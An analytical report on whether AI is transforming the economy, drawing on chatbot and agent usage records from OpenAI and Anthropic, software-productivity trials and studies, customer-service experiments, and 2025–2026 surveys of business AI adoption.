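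Researchers could also check whether AI's progress on work that people have to judge has sped up. This is hard to do with existing trials. The first *Remote Labor Index* results date from October 2025, just as Anthropic's acceleration began, so there is no earlier rate to compare them with, and the test conditions have changed since. Researchers could get that comparison by rerunning the best models of 2024 and 2025 under today's conditions.

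Testing AI on skills with slow feedback requires waiting for results. A retail chain, for example, could ask each new model which sites to lease, save its answers, and compare them with the shops' results two years later. If successive models' advice improved as quickly as their programming, that would be strong evidence that automating AI research can carry other fields along.

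## What usage records show about the move from chatbots to agents

When people use AI as a chatbot, every answer goes through a person, so the amount of useful work it does depends on how much attention people can give it. For example, a retail chain with a model that was excellent at choosing shop sites would still need someone to describe the business, judge the model's answer and sign the leases. Skeptics conclude that chatbots cannot transform an economy, however capable they become. Many people who expect rapid change agree, but expect that change to come from agents.

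### How much a chatbot can speed up one person

Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on a report, six of them on drafting. A chatbot takes over the drafting and does it instantly. The consultant still spends four hours briefing the chatbot and checking what it wrote, so the report takes four hours instead of ten, and the consultant works 2.5 times as fast. In general,

*greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work the person still does*

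A better model can't raise the figure above 2.5 unless it also reduces the time spent on briefing or checking. This is the weak-link argument applied to one person's work. Opening four chat windows doesn't help either, because the consultant still has to spend 16 hours on four reports.

The skeptics' argument also requires that work of this kind be a modest part of the economy, which is probably true. If everybody became 2.5 times as productive over 20 years, the economy would grow about 4.7 percent a year, enough to pass Ramani and Wang's test for transformative AI. But if this work took up a fifth of all working hours, chatbots would free 12 percent of the total, which could allow a one-time rise in output of about 14 percent.

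The formula also measures only speed. If using a chatbot leads the consultant to drop a bad recommendation, that may be worth more than the six hours saved.

### Ways around the limit

Agents with tools can carry out the work and do some of the checking. The analyst Ben Thompson stresses in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) that coding agents now check their programs by running them, without involving the user. If checking took two of the consultant's four hours and an agent reduced that to half an hour, the report would take 2.5 hours and the speed-up would be fourfold. But an agent can't test a consulting report by running it, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

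Lasting memory, which is part of continual learning, would shorten the briefing. If the briefing also fell from two hours to half an hour, the report would take one hour and the speed-up would reach tenfold. Agents already have a crude substitute for lasting memory. Users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, can save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill". A skill might explain how a team lays out its monthly figures.

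In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to join a firm much as a remote employee does. It would learn the job by reading, use a computer as a person does and think for a long time when it needed to. Nobody would have to hand it each task or pass on its results. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", partly because of gains from turning chatbots into agents.

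Colleagues may not welcome an AI employee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that many people there connect their ChatGPT to the company's messaging system (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says their coworkers really dislike it when somebody's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the person asked. A remote employee who can't get help from colleagues is much less useful.

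Robots would remove the need for human hands, though the usage records of chatbots and coding agents are no guide to how soon.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb think the organization of work is the larger obstacle. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), they distinguish *point solutions*, which improve one step without changing the rest of the system, from *system solutions*, which change other steps too. A law firm that gives its lawyers a drafting chatbot has a point solution, because the same partner still reviews the same letters. A system solution might let an agent answer tenants' routine questions directly and send lawyers only the unusual ones. That would eliminate most of the briefing and checking, but the firm would first have to decide who is liable for a wrong answer.

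People could move from chatbots to tools built for particular tasks rather than to agents. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) prefer such tools and argue that chatbots often fail people in complex or high-stakes situations while sounding confident.

### What people asked of ChatGPT in 2025

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) provide the best baseline in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. They used automated classifiers to categorize a representative sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025, when about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. More than 70 percent of use was unrelated to work. Requests for practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations, and programming was a small share.

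The team also sorted messages by what the user wanted. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that 49 percent asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 percent expressed a thought or feeling. Among work messages, 56 percent asked it to produce something. But two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text the user had supplied. Its role in those requests is almost exactly the consultant's, because a person provides the material and then decides what to do with the result.

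David Deming, who co-wrote the study, stresses in his newsletter Forked Lightning that people also use ChatGPT as an adviser and mentor, a role that lists of job tasks don't capture well. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT's economic value comes from helping people make decisions. If so, the speed-up formula leaves out a good part of what chatbots do for people, though it would still take a great many better decisions to transform an economy.

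### Collaborating with Claude and delegating to it

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into *automation*, in which the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further input, and *augmentation*, in which the user works on a task with Claude, has Claude check something, or learns from Claude. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, augmentation accounted for 53 percent of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, up from 52 percent in November, so people who used the chatbot were evidently not turning it into an agent.

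Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 percent of that use as automation. The share had fallen sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the drop to how workflows are classified, so it isn't good evidence that businesses began supervising Claude more closely.

Coding was moving out of the chatbot at the same time. Anthropic (2026) reported from a week's sample in February that computing tasks still made up 35 percent of conversations on the website, but the ten most common tasks accounted for 19 percent of use, down from 24 percent in November. On the API for businesses, which also carries much of the traffic from the coding agent Claude Code, the ten most common tasks grew from 28 percent of use in August 2025 to 33 percent. Chat was therefore spreading across more kinds of work, while delegated work was becoming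 more concentrated in the most common tasks.

The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), compares the same kinds of output in different products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and much of it remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. The product seems to matter more than the model's ability, although people who choose Claude Code may be keener to delegate.

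Other figures in the June report support the skeptical case. In chat and Cowork, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in work typical of the best-paid third of occupations as in work typical of the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. The most valuable work therefore took more of people's attention, and that attention limits how much work a chatbot can do.

People still have to brief Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of those about how to do it. A typical session had four prompts, each of which led to around ten actions.

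Good briefing also led agents to do more work. A prompt from somebody who seemed expert in the task produced 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. A better agent would therefore not remove the need for all of the consultant's hours of briefing, because they are partly how the consultant's knowledge gets into the report.

### Agents at OpenAI and everywhere else

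Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argues in *The Twilight of the Chatbots* (One Useful Thing) that valuable work is shifting from collaborating with chatbots to assigning jobs to agents. His main evidence is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and academic economists. The study compares people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an outside organization, and OpenAI's workers.

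| Percent, June 2026 | Personal accounts | Outside organizations | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1 | 17.3 | nearly all |
| Codex's share of all output from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5 | 63.3 | 99.8 |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9 | 67.4 | 10.7 |
| Codex users who used a saved skill that week | 25.7 | 30.4 | 96.2 |

OpenAI's employees have almost completely moved from chatbots to agents. More than a quarter of Codex users there had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours a day. For the heaviest 1 percent of users, the total was about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Outside OpenAI, most people who had tried Codex still gave it one job at a time.

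Non-technical departments at OpenAI switched to Codex very quickly once they started. Legal and recruiting staff hardly used it in January. By early April, non-technical departments got about a fifth of their AI output from it, and a month later they got about three-quarters. In outside organizations, Codex produced only 1.9 percent of the average legal worker's AI output in June, compared with 26.8 percent of the average engineer's.

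Both groups of lawyers could use the same models, so Johnston and colleagues attribute differences like this to the workplace: access to files, managers' expectations, training and ways of reviewing the work. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* draws the same conclusion. This is good evidence for deployment lag, since most legal departments weren't using an ability they could already buy. It also suggests that the lag can be short when a company pushes adoption. But few companies resemble OpenAI, where staff have unlimited use, get training sessions and can ask the people who built the agent.

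The gap between OpenAI's heaviest-using customers and its typical ones is also widening. The top tenth of firms by AI use produced 8.3 times as much output per user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026).

### Lawyers who write software

Codex use has grown fastest outside engineering. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that between February and the summer, the number of people using Codex each week at the company's business customers grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, but only fivefold in engineering. These multiples start from very small numbers. In June, non-developers were still only about a fifth of Codex's five million weekly users, according to The Next Web.

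Much of what these newcomers delegate is technical. Writing code and running systems or other agents accounted for nearly 75 percent of messages to agents in a sample of more than 10 million business messages. In design departments, coding alone accounted for almost 60 percent. Agents have therefore spread faster to other occupations than to other kinds of work. A lawyer who has an agent write a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts appears in the records as a legal user, but the agent is coding, which is what it does best.

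That is still a real change, because a lawyer who understands contracts no longer needs to know how to program to automate some of the work on them. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software jobs got a result with firm evidence of success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. The rates for at least partial success were 89 and 88 percent.

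Agents also do a growing amount of nontechnical work. Writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 percent of Claude Code sessions between October and April, while fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. In the organizations that Johnston and colleagues studied, sales, marketing and recruiting staff often used Codex to produce documents.

OpenAI says agents spread first in software because code gives them clearer context than most office work does and is easier to check. A skeptic could give the same explanation, but OpenAI expects reinforcement learning and better tests of office work to close the gap. If the explanation is right, agents should do well next in work such as bookkeeping, where the records are complete and the totals have to match, and be much slower to take over negotiating or managing people. Managers use Claude mostly for work other than managing. They made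 up 23 percent of the Claude users who answered an Anthropic survey this spring, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions.

By December 2026, AI companies had largely moved from chatbots to agents, and software developers elsewhere were well into the same change. It had also started in other office jobs, mainly among people who use agents to build small tools, analyze data and write documents. Most people who used AI were still chatting with it. The most detailed records date from the first half of the year, before the latest agents came out, so they probably understate how far office work had moved by December. The change had hardly reached physical work. Few drivers, cooks or builders appear in Claude's records, even as chatbot users.

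Thompson would say that the number of users is the wrong measure, because one person can now direct many agents and a few such people can have a large economic effect. The Codex figures partly support this. Fewer than one in a hundred people with personal accounts used Codex, but they produced about a sixth of all the output. This shows that a small group can use a lot of computing power, but its effect on the economy depends on what it produces.

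### The agents promised for 2025

Sam Altman predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this had not happened. Coding agents were impressive, but nothing comparable existed for other jobs. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, once spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it would be more accurate to speak of the decade of the agent.

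Newport was right about 2025, but agents improved soon afterward. Thompson dates the turning point to December 2025, when Claude Code, running a new model, began to finish coding tasks that took hours. A new version of Codex did the same soon after. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Models also got much better at using websites during 2026, so the drop-down menu is no longer a fair example.

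Newport's conclusion that nobody knew how to build digital employees has held up better. His later essay *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* describes interviews with owners of small businesses that use AI heavily. The owners used AI to write quick, unpolished programs that simplified parts of their operations, much as Newport had done for a consulting firm in a high-school summer job. These programs are point solutions, in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's terms, and none of the owners had replaced large numbers of workers with AI. A few interviews can't establish what is typical, but they match OpenAI's finding that people in non-technical departments largely use agents for technical work.

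### Use and value

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the products whose use they report, and they choose what to publish. Even OpenAI's own figures can give different impressions. In early June, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported the company's statement that more than 60 percent of Codex users ran several tasks at once at some point in the day. Johnston and colleagues counted only jobs in separate threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds, and found that about two-thirds of outside users had no such overlap in a week. The study's figure is more reliable because it has a stated definition.

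Early adopters also differ from most workers. About 30 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey worked in computing, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent were women. Their habits may not be a good guide to how a hospital administrator will use an agent in three years.

Output is a poor measure of value. The median legal employee at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in November 2025, but that doesn't mean the company got 13 times as much legal work done. An agent that fails twice before succeeding produces more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try. OpenAI concedes that a short answer can be worth a lot and a long one very little, and Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future with Some Surprises* (2026) notes that the Codex study doesn't directly prove any gain in productivity.

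The share of personal Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May. A model estimated those hours from the requests of a very small sample of users, and the figures don't show whether Codex completed the work. Anthropic tries to judge whether sessions succeed, but it can't see whether anyone later used the code.

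A direct test of the chatbot arithmetic would require data on how many hours of human attention each finished job takes. The number of prompts is only a rough substitute, because someone who sends a single prompt may have spent the morning writing it and may spend the afternoon checking the result.

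## What workplace studies find about time saved and work delivered

Usage records show how much work people hand to AI, but not how much more they get done. Software is the best field for measuring this, because AI is better at programming than at almost any other paid work and programmers' tools record every step. A programmer saves new code in small batches called *commits*, then opens a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to the product. Every so often the team publishes a *release*, a new version for people to install. If AI's programming skill translated directly into output, faster coding would increase commits, pull requests and releases by similar amounts.

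### Time per task

In the earliest experiments, all participants did the same exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), 95 freelance programmers wrote a simple web server, some with GitHub's Copilot, then an autocomplete tool for code, and some without. The Copilot group was 56 percent faster, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the model's training data probably included many similar programs. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a harder exercise. AI cut the time by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error.

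Both were *randomized trials*, meaning that chance decided who got the AI, so any difference in speed came from the AI or from luck. They are good evidence about those exercises but weak evidence about an ordinary working week.

Becker and colleagues, who ran their trial for METR, randomized real work instead. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 jobs that needed doing in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. For each job, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The measure was

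*average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1*

The developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, including unwritten conventions that the AI didn't pick up.

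The 19 percent figure is now out of date, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Their mistaken estimates still matter because they show that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect.

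By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some jobs out of the trial so they wouldn't have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to the no-AI group.

Suppose a developer has eight two-hour jobs and two 20-hour jobs. AI saves 10 percent of the time on each short job and cuts each long job to two hours. Across all ten jobs, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of two-thirds. If the developer keeps the two long jobs out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

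METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though only a minority of jobs and developers seem to be missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to fill the gap with assumptions that deliberately favor AI, and gets a speed-up of about 20 percent. A participant in the first trial had also held back important jobs and large new projects, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

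Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task takes. Developers told METR that they often worked on something else while an agent ran, and then couldn't say how much time they had spent on the first task.

Even an accurate measure of time saved wouldn't measure value. Suppose an agent helps a programmer build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If the dashboard is worth only two hours of the programmer's time, nobody would have built it before, and the gain is one hour, not nine. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey this spring. Other researchers asked developers what AI had unlocked for them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports that 45 percent of the answers described familiar work done faster, while 37 percent described work that had previously been beyond the developers or not worth the effort. Timing people on jobs they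 would have done anyway misses the gain from this second kind of work.

### A company that ordered a doubling

Following a whole company avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

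This was an observational study of one firm, where developers chose when to start using AI. The keenest were already more productive, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, and adjusted for changes in colleagues' output over the same months. If a developer's output rose by 50 percent while that of similar colleagues rose by 20 percent, the method would attribute a 25 percent gain to AI (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

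The cautious estimate for April 2026 is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and grew with use. Other statistical methods gave average gains of 14 to 42 percent over the whole period after adoption, so the existence of a gain is much more certain than its size. He and colleagues regard the firm as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. In codebases started before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero, which fits METR's first trial.

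The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people apparently didn't split their changes into smaller ones to meet the target, though it gave them a reason to. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, so quality didn't drop suddenly, although this measure misses faults that nobody notices for a year.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Even so, changes written by AI took about 20 percent longer than others of the same size to get from first human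 review to completion.

Other organizations show a milder version of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed changes with traces of AI less often than other changes, and the gap was typically about eight percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level on changes with traces of AI, and to 46 percent on other changes. Some of those other changes probably contained AI code too, but reviewers may also have had less time for everything.

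### From code to downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, beyond pull requests to software releases. The study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, before most people had such tools. The table shows the average change after developers had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

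| Weekly output per developer | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180 percent and releases 30 percent. Both figures average each person's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as busy ones. If one developer goes from one commit to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent but total output rises only 11 percent. The agents that people work alongside raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active.

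This evidence is also observational, so people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised commits by 23 percent. The AI effect is far too large for busy periods alone to explain. The release figure is less secure because it leaves out agents that work alone and covers only developers who had already been publishing releases.

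Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of weak links, in which each step combines the work coming from the step before with a fixed amount of human effort. They estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If one step's output is multiplied by *u*, the next step's output is multiplied by

*(0.75 × u^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)*

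Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula five times, from lines to files and eventually to releases, gives a 9 percent rise in releases, close to the 10 percent that Demirer and colleagues measured. Unlimited free code would raise releases by almost the same amount, because people would still have to do the rest of the work.

The remaining work includes testing, fitting changes together and agreeing on what to publish. GitHub's records don't show how much of the delay comes from coordinating people and how much from the technical work.

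More software reached the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level. But people didn't use more of it. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads, or for iPhones the ratings, that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores they could measure. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

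Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or good ones are getting lost among the rest. Either way, the people who might use the apps have no more free time than before. The figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves and don't put in an app store, such as a program that a lawyer has an agent write to search one firm's contracts.

### Customer service and office work

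The best-known study outside software, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found that customer-support workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour when a chatbot suggested replies. The study covered 5,172 workers at one company that introduced the tool in stages, and it compared workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it. The timing wasn't random. The study is good evidence that an assistant can help with this job, but it doesn't show that every office would gain 15 percent.

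Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality. The best workers became only slightly faster, and their quality fell slightly. In programming, experienced workers may benefit more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers gained. A novice can send a customer a good suggested reply unchanged, but it takes experience to notice that plausible code is wrong.

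An agent that deals with customers itself is closer to what optimists have in mind. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao in August 2024. Of 647 service workers, 302 supervised an agent that handled standard requests, while the others did everything themselves. Chats that the agent was eligible to handle became 16.8 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

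Across all chats, the time saved was only 3.2 percent, because 5.8 percent of chats were eligible. A 16.8 percent saving on those chats comes to about 1 percent of the total. Most of the remaining saving probably came from the other chats, which became slightly shorter and got better ratings. Workers with an agent switched away from those chats less often.

People had to take over 65 percent of the chats that the agent started. When the agent couldn't solve a technical problem, the chat took 19 percent longer than a similar one handled entirely by a person, but customers were about as satisfied. When the monitoring software flagged a chat because the customer was getting annoyed, the chat took 41 percent longer and the rating fell by 0.93 points, though the damage was smaller if a worker took over earlier. Workers sent fewer messages to these annoyed customers, perhaps because they thought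 they had already lost them.

Taobao chose at random who got the agent, so the overall effects are reliable for that system and those workers. The comparisons between kinds of takeover are less certain because they depend on matching similar chats. Today's agents are much better than the 2024 agent, so workers would probably need to step in less often.

Evidence from other professions is thinner. According to *agents change work by lowering the cost of execution*, a 2026 study of Perplexity's agent combined records of the agent's actions with interviews and with language models' estimates of how long the same work would have taken people. The study did not randomly assign users to the agent. It can show what professionals choose to delegate, but the accuracy of its figures for hours saved depends on the models' estimates.

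### Lasting bottlenecks or slow adjustment

A skeptic would say that output has lagged because people still have to review, decide and buy. An optimist would say that companies have had capable agents for about a year and have hardly begun to reorganize around them. If so, gains should keep growing within a company as it learns.

He and colleagues found that pattern, with a doubling only after about nine months of use. But the models improved during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of practice. Evidence from Demirer and colleagues partly separates the two. People who adopted Copilot in mid-2022 used essentially the same model for the rest of that year, and their gains didn't grow. Early Claude Code users' gains leveled off under two versions of Claude Opus, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Better models therefore seem to have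 mattered more than practice, at least for individual programmers.

That gives the skeptics only limited support, because the models are still improving and agents have started to take over the later steps. The chain model fits the results for autocomplete well, but it predicts much smaller gains from agents than they have produced. Even with unlimited code, it allows increases of at most 59 percent in files changed and 9 percent in releases, but agents that people work alongside raised them by 187 and 20 percent. The bottleneck has moved, though the 20 percent gain in releases is still small next to an eightfold increase in lines of code.

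The change in reviewing at He and colleagues' company could support either side. The company got past its shortage of reviewers largely by having people check less. If the code holds up for several years, much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. If the code accumulates faults that nobody understands well enough to fix, the company has only postponed the work.

Reorganizing a company also involves more than programmers learning a tool. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI investment to lasting, firm-specific know-how that workers build up on the job. Such gains would take years to show fully, which favors the optimists' explanation for the small effects so far. A rival also couldn't get them just by buying the same model. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, the registration of a Harvard Business School trial, describes comparing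 ways for a large company to develop agents. But its listed dates cover only ten days in February 2026, hardly long enough for a company to change how it works.

Limited demand is a harder objection for the optimists to answer, because reorganizing a software company doesn't give its customers more time to use apps. That limit matters less for software that does a job nobody wants to spend time on. If a hospital's billing program starts to settle claims by itself, the hospital saves staff time even if downloads don't increase.

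## What surveys and official statistics show about adoption, productivity and jobs

Workplace studies follow particular groups, such as the programmers at one company. If AI were transforming the economy, its effects should also appear in national statistics. These cover far more people than workplace studies do, but they come out late, and AI's effect on them is hard to separate from that of many other factors.

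### Why estimates of adoption disagree

Recent survey estimates of the share of American businesses that use AI range from 25 to 86 percent. These estimates can all be accurate, because the surveys cover different businesses and define use differently.

The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau, which sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A bakery owner who used ChatGPT only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no. The bureau then widened the question to "any of its business functions", and the same owner should now answer yes. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about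 30 percent said yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of the increase must come from the change in wording.

The table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the bureau's figure for firms of all sizes rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent at the start of November 2026. In October the bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order. The figure slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and then recovered, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many people.

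The bureau counts every firm equally, and most firms are small. A town might have nine cafés with five employees each and a hospital with 455. If only the hospital uses AI, 10 percent of the town's employers use it, but the hospital employs 91 percent of the town's workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

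Other surveys ask workers instead of firms. The Real-Time Population Survey, run by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, counts anybody who uses generative AI for work, even if their employer doesn't know. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent did in November 2025. Daily use is much rarer. An Economist article in Mint gives Bick's figure for August 2025 as 12.6 percent of working-age adults. The article also cites a poll by the software firm Dayforce in which 87 percent of executives but only 27 percent of ordinary employees used AI on the job, so a survey of executives will make AI look more widespread than a survey of employees.

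Payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, show that 56.8 percent of its customers paid for AI in October 2026, according to its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that payment records also miss free tools and the AI features inside other software.

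The 86 percent figure for AI adoption among US small businesses comes from 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training program for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sign up for business training are probably keener than most to try new tools.

| Who counts as a user | Percent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted equally (Census Bureau) | 25.0 | early November 2026 |
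| US firms, weighted by employment (Census Bureau) | 32 | winter 2025–26 |
| People using generative AI for work (Bick and colleagues) | about 41 | November 2025 |
| Ramp customers that pay for AI | 56.8 | October 2026 |
| Graduates of the Goldman Sachs program | 86 | August 2026 |

The Census Bureau's figure is the best guide to how many firms use AI, because its sample represents the whole country. The worker survey is a better guide to how many people use AI, though its latest result is a year old.

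### The stall of late 2025 and the rise since

In autumn 2025, AI adoption appeared to have stopped growing. Mint reported that the employment-weighted Census figure had fallen by a percentage point, to 11 percent. A survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work had dropped from 46 percent in June to 37 percent in September. Among Ramp's customers, adoption had leveled off after reaching 40 percent early in the year.

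The stall did not last. According to Allen, Bick's survey recorded its strongest growth in the final quarter of 2025. The Census figure has since risen by about 0.7 points a month, with the survey question's wording unchanged. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the first months of 2026, between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By November the actual share was above that range. In 2023, by contrast, firms were too optimistic. They expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's account of a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

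At the present pace, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. That is fast for business equipment but slow compared with forecasts that AI will transform the economy by 2028. The pace may change, though, since new technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Ramp's economist thinks adoption among Ramp's customers is already near the top of that curve. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, he expects further growth to come from heavier use by firms that already pay for AI.

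A skeptic can accept every adoption figure in the table and still say that most firms have barely started using AI. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, less than the $20 price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. A firm at roughly the 90th percentile spends about $800 per employee, and the typical firm in the top 1 percent spends $10,200. Only 15 percent of the Goldman Sachs graduates said they had fully built AI into their core operations.

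### What executives have noticed

The largest survey of effects, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, early 2026), supports that view. It covered about 6,000 executives in four countries. About two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was only about 1.5 hours a week. Nearly 90 percent of firms had seen no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years.

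The short time spent using AI largely explains the missing effects. An hour and a half a week is under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. If everyone in a firm used AI that much, and it made those hours a quarter more productive, the firm's output would rise by about 0.9 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 percent a year, which few executives could detect among changes in prices, staff and customers. Their answers are therefore good evidence that AI has not had large effects, but they do little to rule out small ones.

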